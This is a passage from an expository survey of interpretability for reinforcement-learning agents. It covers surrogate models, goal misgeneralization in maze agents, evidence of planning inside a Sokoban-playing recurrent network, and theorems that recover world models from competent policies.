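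A natural variable can be misleading, as maze agents trained on colored objects show. Di Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that such agents seemed to go by an object's color rather than its shape when the choice was ambiguous. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in more than 10 million episodes. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one color channel, which is one of the red, green and blue grids that make up the image. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary. A tree with the variables "same color" and "same shape" would split on color and predict these agents well. But a network that uses only the green channel cannot distinguish pure yellow from pure green,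 because both have the same value there, so "it goes for yellow things" would be the wrong account of that network.

### Two interchangeable splits

When two variables usually have the same value, a tree can use either one and lose almost no accuracy. In an invented game, let $L$ be true when the ball is left of the paddle and $M$ be true when the ball is moving left. The two are equal in 98 percent of 10,000 recorded states. The network moves the paddle left only if both are true. Tree A tests only $L$, and tree B tests only $M$.

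| $L$ | $M$ | States | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4,900 | left | left | left |
| false | false | 4,900 | right | right | right |
| true | false | 100 | right | left | right |
| false | true | 100 | right | right | left |

Each tree agrees with the network in 9,900 states, or 99 percent. The network needs both where the ball is and where it is going, but someone who saw only one tree would conclude that it uses only the ball's current position (tree A) or only where the ball is going (tree B).

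The fitting algorithm still has to pick one variable, and its choice depends on chance variation in the sample. If the two kinds of mixed state are equally common in the game, 200 of them will split 107 to 93 or more unevenly in about 36 percent of samples. One tree then scores slightly higher, but the other may score higher on the next sample. The problem can also occur when the network uses only one variable. If it used only $L$, tree B would test the wrong variable and still score 98 percent.

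A tree with two tests can reproduce this network's rule exactly, and it can test $L$ and $M$ in either order, though the network itself might not process them in any order.

The useful states are the 200 mixed ones, where trees A and B always disagree and each matches the network in exactly half. A researcher who can edit the game can produce more such states by changing the ball's direction but not its position. This edit shows which variable affects the action, but not what represents that variable inside the network.

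### Features in many places, used in some of them

A tree has an identifiable node for each test, whereas a network may hold the same information in many layers and may use only some of the copies.

In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) studied an agent that plays a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. They trained linear probes to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 with no cheese. At the output of every main convolutional stage, the probes scored 99.88 or 100 percent on a measure that reaches 100 only when a probe makes no errors. Even the probe on the first layer scored that high, which is unsurprising because the cheese is visible in the image. Since the comparison mazes contained no cheese anywhere, a probe could also reach these scores without distinguishing that position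 from any other.

Information can pass through a part of a network that does nothing with it, as one result in their table shows. The network contains residual blocks, each of which performs a computation and adds the result to a copy of the block's input. In one block, a probe for cheese scored 0 on the result of the computation and 100 percent on the block's output, because the copy had carried the information. A researcher who probed only the output might have wrongly concluded that the block detected cheese.

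Oozeer and colleagues also knocked out the network's entire last convolutional layer. The agent still solved the 20 test mazes, although it took more steps on average. It failed when they knocked out all the convolutions. This kind of redundancy makes negative results hard to interpret. If two parts of a network can each do a job, removing either one alone may change nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that neither is involved.

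### A maze agent studied from outside

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a single agent through both its behavior and its activations. Di Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what it was trained for. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply small filters across an image. The agent has no memory and sees the whole maze as a 64-by-64-pixel image. During training it earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which always lay within the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and sometimes reached neither.

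These mazes contain no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually overlap at first, then separate at what the researchers call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes and discarded those with no decision square or with cheese in the top-right block. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of the remaining 5,239.

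They then tried to predict from the maze alone whether it would do so, using logistic regression:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

Here $d_1$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, $d_2$ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and $d_3$ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are all negative, so a greater distance lowers the predicted probability of reaching the cheese. On mazes not used for fitting, the regression was right 82.4 percent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4 percent of the time, so the regression made a little over a third fewer errors.

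The regression is a surrogate for the agent's destination rather than its individual moves, but the same question about variables applies. The researchers chose the candidate distances after watching videos of the agent and noting what seemed to matter, whereas the network received only pixels.

Two of the three distances, the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, are close substitutes, with a correlation of 0.886. The accuracies that Mini and colleagues report for different combinations reflect this.

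| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without steps to the cheese ($d_2$) | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to the cheese ($d_3$) | 81.7% |
| Without cheese-to-corner distance ($d_1$) | 75.9% |
| Cheese-to-corner distance alone | 77.3% |

Leaving out either $d_2$ or $d_3$ lowers the regression's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but leaving out both lowers it by about five. The regression therefore needs a measure of the distance from the decision square to the cheese, but it hardly matters which one.

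It mattered to the researchers, though, because an agent that simply wanted its reward soon should respond to the number of steps and not to the straight-line distance through walls. They took the apparent effect of straight-line distance as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is thin. In a more detailed analysis, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (2023), Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner report that dropping $d_3$ did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mini and colleagues also fitted the regression to 13 networks trained with differently sized cheese regions, including the one they studied most. In four of them, the weight on $d_3$ was zero or positive. A zero weight does not rule out an effect, because their fitting method tends to drop one of two correlated variables.

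The original write-up, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 2023), included the distance from the decision square to the top-right region in its regression, a variable the researchers later abandoned. With this and three other distances, the regression reached 83.3 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 69.1 percent in that sample. The variable's weight was positive, so the agent was more likely to choose cheese when the corner was far away. A reader plausibly suggested that a longer walk makes the corner less attractive. But when the regression used this distance alone, the weight was negative. Grietzer and Turner found that adding practically any fourth variable improved accuracy, often with the sign of its weight reversed, and concluded that the effect was a statistical artifact. Better predictions and a plausible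 explanation were not enough to show that the distance influenced the agent.

The best outside evidence came from mazes that Grietzer and Turner edited by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the agent reliably became less likely to step toward the cheese. Their edits apply the same remedy as creating mixed states in the ball game. The result supports a real influence of path length on the choice, but the edits also move walls, and the network might respond to their new arrangement without computing anything like a number of steps.

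### The same agent studied from inside

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations produced by applying the same filters at every position, so it roughly maps where in the maze those filters respond. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 in which high activations followed it.

They tested these channels by patching in activations from another maze, the donor. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, a donor with cheese in the same place should leave the agent's behavior unchanged, even if the walls differ, and a donor with cheese elsewhere should change it. Across 200 mazes, patching changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the donor's cheese was in a different position, and in 11 percent when it was in the same position.

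The difference is good evidence that the network uses the cheese position in these channels. The 11 percent means that the channels also carry something else that affects behavior, or that activations from a different maze disturb the network. The evidence was weaker in a second measurement, which averaged the change in action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes. The probabilities changed by 1.26 percent when the donor's cheese was in a random position and by 0.88 percent when it was in the same position. For 11 other channels chosen at random, they changed by 0.54 and 0.60 percent. The position of the cheese therefore made a difference only in the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But copying activations from a maze with the cheese in the same position, which should have been harmless, disturbed behavior more in those channels than in the random ones. Mini and colleagues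 acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have selected channels with large effects on actions in general.

In one intervention, they changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. They set a single point in channel 55 to a high value, as if the cheese were there, and the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. The intervention worked less well for targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner.

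To measure the effect, the researchers removed the cheese, picked a target square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the shortest path to it. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. An agent that took each correct step with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without deviating about 3 percent of the time. The edits made the agent more likely to head for the target but did not give the researchers full control over it.

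Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network contains other cheese-seeking circuits that they had not found. Part of the difference might instead arise because the edits were crude, since a single high activation poorly reproduces the full effect of real cheese on a layer. Either way, the 11 channels don't fully account for how cheese affects the agent.

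The channels also differ in their effects on the agent. Turner and colleagues report that editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seemed to influence the agent only in certain parts of the maze. In a later experiment, Mini and colleagues used a subset of seven channels that they labeled "effective". A channel can therefore track the cheese's position closely without giving an experimenter much control over where the agent goes.

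Another experiment helps to identify this information. The researchers recorded the whole layer's activations with the agent at the starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, then subtracted the difference throughout the agent's run. The agent mostly ignored the cheese. The same subtraction worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, and adding the difference instead had no appreciable effect. Both results fit the idea that the subtraction hides cheese at one place, since adding a signal for cheese that the network already detects would change little. A commenter on the original write-up objected that channel 55 may encode only where the cheese is, not a motivation to seek it, which matters for claims about the agent's goals.

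The behavioral and mechanistic results match less closely than one might expect, because the regression uses distances while the feature the researchers found in the network is a position. They did not identify activations that encode any of the three distances. The layer they studied, halfway through the network, could hardly encode a long path length, because convolutional filters combine only neighboring positions and an activation near the cheese has not yet received information from distant parts of the maze. Later layers might compute a path length, or the agent's sensitivity to distance might be a by-product of many local responses, without the network computing any distance.

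The regression predicts the agent's destination fairly well in mazes of this kind. The interventions show that particular channels hold information about the cheese's position and that this information affects the agent's moves. Neither shows how the network finds a route or how it chooses between the cheese and the corner. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

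### Later studies of maze agents

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up on the same network, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer, closer to the output, can be read as "go up", "go right" and so on. The investigation began with two mazes that differed by a single wall, so the way to the cheese was up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 responded very differently to the two mazes.

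In the training mazes, the cheese lay in the top-right block, and its direction almost always matched the direction of the agent's next move. When total activation in channel 121 exceeded 30 in such mazes, the path to the cheese almost always led up, so "the cheese is up" would have been a reasonable label for the channel. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95 percent of 1,000 mazes in which the channel was highly active, although the cheese usually lay in another direction. "Go up" is therefore the better label. Correlated variables can mislead a researcher who names an internal feature, just as they can mislead one who reads a surrogate tree.

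Changing the values of channel 121 raised the agent's success from 40 to 52 percent in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The channel therefore contributes to the agent's failures, but most of them remained. In another test, setting 16 apparently important channels to zero changed the agent's behavior considerably, but the agent still went to the cheese. The post proposes that the final layers add up many such influences and that the agent follows the strongest total. This hypothesis would supply part of the account that Mini and colleagues lacked, but the post does not trace how the 11 cheese-tracking channels feed into the later channels.

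In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected activation maps from a network of the same family. They found responses to walls, paths and corners in the first layer. Several maps in a later block responded near the mouse, but none responded only at the cheese. They suggested, among other possibilities, that the network might ignore cheese. That cannot be true of the network Mini and colleagues studied, because its behavior changed when they altered its cheese-tracking channels. Inspecting one layer by eye is also a weak way to show that a feature is absent.

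Their behavioral test is more informative. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with a probability above 80 percent, which could reflect a preference for moving up or for the top-right corner. Trim and Grayston then built a maze in which the route to the corner began with a step left, and the agent chose left with a probability of 96 percent. One maze is little evidence, but this one separates a preference for moving up from a preference for the corner, which ordinary mazes do not.

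More recent work has greatly extended the outside approach. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach objects of a given color and shape, either one object or two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. They gave each object a score for each agent and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

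$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

Across 108 agents, scores fitted to some of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs. A second model predicts an agent's choices from its training history by simulating how a few hidden quantities change during training. Brown and Young note that enough hidden quantities could capture any agent's behavior, since one could use all the network's weights, so they look for a small set with readable meanings. Because they fit the model to the agents' choices and not to their activations, its hidden quantities are variables in a surrogate, even if they predict those choices well.

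Brown and Young also found that shape generally influenced their agents' choices more than color did, whereas Di Langosco and colleagues had observed the opposite. The studies used different mazes and objects, so the results don't necessarily conflict. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced the earlier preference for color to a single color channel, so a variable called "color" can predict the choices of two networks while corresponding to different features in each.

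## Planning inside the network and surrogates that only react

Mini and colleagues found channels that encode the position of the cheese, but they could not explain how the maze agent finds its way there. The network might compute a route before the agent moves, or it might only react to the current square. A surrogate tree that predicts the agent's moves can't show which it does, because the tree only reacts to the current state and doesn't compute future ones.

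### What counts as planning

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and defines an agent as planning if it meets three conditions.

1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence which action it takes.

Earlier definitions usually also required the agent to have an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts how the environment responds to actions. MuZero, a game-playing program, has one and searches through it before every move. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement so they can ask whether model-free agents, which learn from reward without such a component, can plan. Under their definition, a model-free agent can still count as planning, provided it predicts the consequences of its plans in some way.

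All three conditions concern what happens between the observation and the action, not which action results, so a record of actions is weak evidence of whether any of them holds.

### Planners copied by trees, heuristics copied by search

A hypothetical robot moves around a walled grid of 50 squares with a charging station in one corner. Before each move, its program lists the squares it could reach in one step, then in two steps, and so on until the list includes the charger. The robot then takes the first step of the shortest route. This program plans because it forms routes, predicts where they lead and acts on the result.

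We could run the program once from each square and store the 50 moves in a decision tree. The tree would make the same move as the program in every square, but it would never form a route, because the program did all the searching before the tree existed.

Engineers sometimes replace a planner with a reactive policy on purpose, because searching before every move is slow. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes how training can build the results of optimization into a policy's parameters, so the agent doesn't have to solve a planning problem each time it acts. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) presents a controller that replaces search through a learned world model with a network that maps the current state and the goal directly to the next action. An earlier version could identify the action linking two neighboring states almost perfectly, but it planned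 poorly because it drew a straight line between its representations of the start and the goal, and the points along that line did not form a valid path.

The opposite mismatch, in which the surrogate plans and the network only reacts, is just as easy to produce. In a grid without walls, a network could compare the robot's coordinates with the charger's and move along whichever axis has the larger gap. Every such move lies on some shortest route, so a search program with a suitable rule for breaking ties would make the same moves. A researcher who used the search program as a surrogate would have a readable account of the robot's behavior, but it would describe a search through possible routes that the network never performs.

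Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) raise the first of these cases in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, where they ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They avoid definitions that depend on an agent's inner workings and take what they call a behaviourist approach, which measures planning by its effects. That is reasonable for someone who wants an agent with foresight, but it leaves open the question about mechanism, for which their agent later became the main test case.

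### Sokoban and extra time to think

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have a playable area of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own version of the agent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they list the rewards as +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level, and −0.1 for every step.

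The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its core has three layers, each of which stores 32 channels of activations for every square of the board and carries them from one move to the next. Convolutional filters update each square's activations from those of its neighbors. The three layers run three times per move, in passes called ticks. The network outputs action probabilities and an estimate of future reward. Its designers gave it no component for simulating the game.

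Guez and colleagues expected a planning agent to handle new layouts, to learn from relatively little data and to benefit from extra thinking time. Their DRC did well on all three. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels that the DRC and some other agents solved.

| Agent | After 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80 | 99 |
| Large feed-forward network (ResNet) | 14 | 96 |
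| Plain convolutional network | 25 | 92 |
| I2A, which simulates future moves | 21 | 84 |

The results also show why a high score is poor evidence of planning. I2A uses a model of the game to look ahead, yet it scored lower than two networks with no memory and no built-in lookahead.

Giving the agent extra time to think is a better test. The experimenter shows the agent the opening board several times and ignores the actions it chooses, then lets it play normally. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six of these thinking steps increased the success rate by 4.7 percent, with larger gains on levels that have longer solutions. In levels where placing the first box can block the rest, the agent without extra time pushed that box onto a target about four steps too early, a mistake that six thinking steps prevented.

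The network also gains time to think by moving without making progress. Early in a level, it often walks in a cycle back to its starting position, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pacing. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post on the same network, reports that when the experimenters provide thinking time, the network finds the solution during that time and carries it out immediately.

A deterministic tree whose only input is the current board cannot reproduce pacing, in which an agent walks in a cycle and later leaves it. To leave the cycle, the agent must take a different action on a board it has already encountered, but the tree always outputs the same action for the same board. If the tree copies the agent's first choice, it repeats the cycle until the episode ends. The agent's behavior alone therefore shows that its network carries information over from earlier steps and that this information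 affects its moves. A surrogate with memory could reproduce this behavior.

It is harder to show that the network uses the extra time to plan. Bush and colleagues point out that complex learned heuristics could also produce planning-like behavior. For example, the filters reach only nearby squares, so a network may need several ticks to combine information from opposite sides of the board, even if it only reacts to that information. The DRC has a shortcut that shares averages and maximum values across the whole board, but these contain much less detail. More ticks could therefore improve the network's moves even if it never evaluates routes.

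Thinking time can provide the kind of evidence that Pylyshyn wanted from reaction times, which is unavailable for a feed-forward network. A* is a standard search algorithm that extends the most promising partial solution first, and the number of positions it examines measures how hard a level is for it. If the network worked like A*, it should need more thinking time on levels where A* examines more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such correlation. This counts against A* as an account of the network, even on levels where the two make identical moves, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of search.

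### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC that they had trained on 250 million moves. They guessed that a planner for this game would track, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". The correct values depend on how the agent plays the rest of the episode, so a probe that predicts them from the agent's current activations is predicting its future moves.

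Each of their main probes was linear and used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Since the agent never visits most squares again, a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the macro F1 score, which measures performance on each of the five classes separately and averages the results.

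Probes trained on the raw board served as a comparison. A sufficiently powerful probe might compute a plan itself from the positions of the walls and boxes, so its success would be little evidence about the network. The probes on activations did far better than those on the raw board. Giving a probe a 3-by-3 patch instead of one square helped considerably with the raw board but hardly at all with activations. The network therefore stores the forecast for each square at that square.

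The comparison is limited because its raw-board probes received only a small patch of the board. Their failure shows that the network combines information from elsewhere on the board, but not that it does so by planning. A reactive network could also contain predictions of its own later moves.

Changes in these forecasts are evidence that the network forms plans step by step. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the forecasts grew more accurate over these ticks. In individual levels, the forecast pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one case, the network first represented a direct route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it changed which target a box would go to.

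Some routes grew forward from a box, others grew backward from a target, and several often grew at once. Bush and colleagues say this strongly resembles parallel bidirectional search, a method that extends many partial routes from both ends until they meet. They support this with selected examples, which they present as qualitative evidence.

The forecasts and the benefit from thinking time also appeared together during training. Bush and colleagues tested copies of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training. Copies with better forecasts tended to solve more additional levels when given five thinking steps. This is a correlation, and general improvement in play might account for some of it.

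### Changing the plan

To test whether the forecasts affect the agent's moves, Bush and colleagues altered the forecasts. A linear probe has a list of weights for each answer, and adding those weights to the activations at a square makes the network represent that answer more strongly there. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

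Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added a vector for "never" along the short route and a vector for a direction at the start of the long one, then let the agent play. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the average success rates in percent.

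| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The network uses the forecasts. Blocking the short route locally might make any agent turn away, but the altered agent went on to complete the long route. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the forecasts on other squares also changed to match. However, some random vectors must have diverted the agent fairly often too, because their success rate on the agent's path varied by more than 30 percentage points between vectors. The comparison is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where the success rate was 80.6 percent, against 4.1 percent for random vectors.

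These levels were simple, and each had an obvious alternative. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on ordinary difficult levels. Editing the forecast of a box's next push produced the chosen push in 49.3 percent of cases. The edits tended to fail when the push would have trapped the box. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5 percent of cases. Edits to the forecast of the agent's own steps had much less effect, with rates of 7.1 and 20.7 percent on the same two measures. The network seems to plan mainly where the boxes go and to derive the agent's steps from that.

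### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe the computation in much more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined all 96 channels of the trained DRC from the 2024 study and found that 59 are what they call path channels, most of which stand for a single direction. If a "right" channel for boxes is highly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed right. Researchers therefore no longer need a probe to read the plan.

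The network builds a route as follows.

1. Filters that respond to the image of the board activate path channels beside each box, target and the agent. These are the first squares of possible routes.
2. At each tick, other filters extend the routes. An active "right" channel activates the same channel one square further to the right. A matching set of filters works in reverse, so routes also grow backward from the targets.
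3. Weaker filters pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. Because they are weaker, routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which stops the route. The extension filters then carry the negative activation back along the route and erase its last few steps, so an alternative can take over.
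5. Where two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other. The stronger one soon silences the weaker.
6. A further set of channels picks out the next move at the agent's own square and passes it to the output.

Some path channels store moves for later. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over. The activation then moves to a short-term channel.

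Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the difference doesn't come only from the number of channels. In another test, on a level with two equally good routes, removing the filters that make two directions compete left both routes active. Strengthening the extension filters by a factor of 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer wall). The researchers also found the main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

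The account is partial. The researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they call what they found a "planning-like algorithm".

It may also explain the result about thinking time. Routes grow by a few squares per tick, and many grow at once, so the time the network needs should depend more on route length than on how many positions A* would examine one by one. Taufeeque and colleagues did find in 2024 that extra time helps most in levels with long solutions.

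### Does it evaluate its plans?

There is strong evidence that the network forms plans and that these plans affect its actions. The dispute is over the second condition, that the network evaluates plans by predicting their consequences.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished having a plan from searching for one. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and they didn't find several plans represented at the same time or any mechanism for choosing between them. On this view, the network keeps improving a single plan by rules of thumb.

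The path-channel paper supplies part of what was missing. It shows two routes active at once and a mechanism that selects between them. It also finds part of a world model, because the extension filters encode where a box ends up after each push. When negative activation from a wall travels back along a route and erases the steps that led there, the network has in effect predicted that the route will fail and acted on that prediction.

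The way the network chooses between two workable routes is less like evaluation. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, so a network that compared predicted rewards should give a longer route a lower value, but the path channels don't encode this difference. The network generally chooses the shorter route because that route connects the box and target first and then suppresses the other. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. When the routes are equally long, a fixed bias in the weights determines the choice.

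Whether such a race counts as evaluation depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues allow any method of predicting consequences, so the DRC meets their definition. It only partly meets the stricter definition of search, because it compares the strength of activations, and nobody has shown that this strength represents how good the outcome will be. There is good evidence that the network plans box routes and rejects those it finds to be blocked, but not that it picks the route with the highest expected reward, even though the second description would predict many of the same moves.

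Most of this work concerns one type of network in one game, though Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a feed-forward network that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. A tree distilled from any of these agents would not show the planning inside the network.

### What competence reveals about a world model

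All the evidence for planning so far required access to activations, but behavior can support a related conclusion. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is competent at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines a world model. A world model here is an estimate of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

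The theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal as part of its input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The agent must be able to see the full state, and the environment must have finitely many states, fixed probabilities, at least two actions and some way of getting from any state to any other. Finally, for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $p$ be the true value of $P_{ss'}(a)$. The policy then determines an estimate $\hat p$ whose error satisfies

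$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101 gives an error of at most about 0.07. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, needs a depth of 901 for the same bound. An agent can fail often and still reveal an accurate model if it is competent at long enough goals.

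The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot on ice drives forward from a certain square and reaches the next square with an unknown probability $p$. The experimenter offers it a choice between two ways to succeed.

- Turn left now. Then make ten attempts to drive forward from that square, of which at most $r$ succeed.
- Turn right now. Then make ten such attempts, of which more than $r$ succeed.

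The robot can't affect whether an attempt succeeds, so it should choose whichever outcome is likelier, and its first turn shows which one it chose. The experimenter repeats the question for every $r$ from 0 to 10. The robot turns right when $r$ is small, because more than $r$ successes is then the likelier outcome, and left when $r$ is large. If $p$ is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35 percent and the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so an optimal robot switches to turning left at $r = 7$. An experimenter who sees this switch can conclude that $p$ lies between about 0.65 and 0.74.

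More attempts narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late because the two options have similar chances near the switching point, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model.

Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's goals concern only the state immediately after its first action, even a perfect policy for all such goals gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. To be optimal, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state. It would make the same choice whether two actions had chances of 90 and 10 percent or 51 and 49. Richens and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for any value of the transition probability in question, from 0 to 1.

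In an experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

The theorem does not cover the Sokoban agent. That agent has only one task, so nobody can give it either-or goals. Sokoban also violates the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because the player cannot move a box out of a corner.

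### Later versions of the result

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with stochastic policies and to partially observed environments. Randomness makes the error bound worse, and this version requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because otherwise the agent could choose its first action by coin toss every time and reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

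The goals in the paper's proof have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can wander at random and will eventually make all the required attempts. Cifuentes notes that the agent needs to understand only the arithmetic of which outcome is more likely. A stored list of first actions would work just as well as the arithmetic, so an agent could answer every question in the proof correctly without planning a route. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if goals had to be achieved quickly.

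*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers a world model from an agent's action values, which are its estimates of the future reward that follows each action. Values for a single goal may not be enough. In a maze where only the cheese gives a reward, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the cheese. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, every square three steps away is worth $0.9^3$, or 0.729. If an action leads to one of these squares, we can't tell which one from the action's value.

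A second goal can separate them, because two squares at the same distance from the cheese may be at different distances from the door. In general, each goal $g$ adds one equation for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P_{ss'}(a)\,\big[r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)\big],$$

where $Q$ is the action value, $r$ is the reward for arriving in $s'$ and $V$ is the value of continuing from there. Everything except $P$ is known, so enough sufficiently different goals leave only one solution. Letcher and colleagues needed one goal for an ordinary four-room grid, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent aside, and 20 when it could be teleported.

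They also extracted a model from an agent that controls a simulated arm and had trained on only four goals, all about position. Policies they then trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at reaching chosen rotation speeds. The original agent's values therefore contained information about speeds that none of its goals required. But acting on that information took a separate training run, and its presence in the values doesn't show that the original agent ever used it to plan.

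### The same model from a tree

The recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues takes only the policy as input. They count this as an advantage because the procedure works even when nobody can inspect the agent's activations. Relying only on the policy also limits what the result can show about a network.

A very large decision tree could take the history and the goal as input and return the network's action in every case. An experimenter who asked the tree the same either-or questions would get the same answers and compute the same world model. Yet no part of the tree predicts what happens next. Its leaves hold only actions, and the experimenter has to compare its answers across many goals to get the transition probabilities. The theorem therefore establishes that the policy contains information about the environment, but not that the network uses a representation of the environment when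 choosing an action. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, and write that they prove a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

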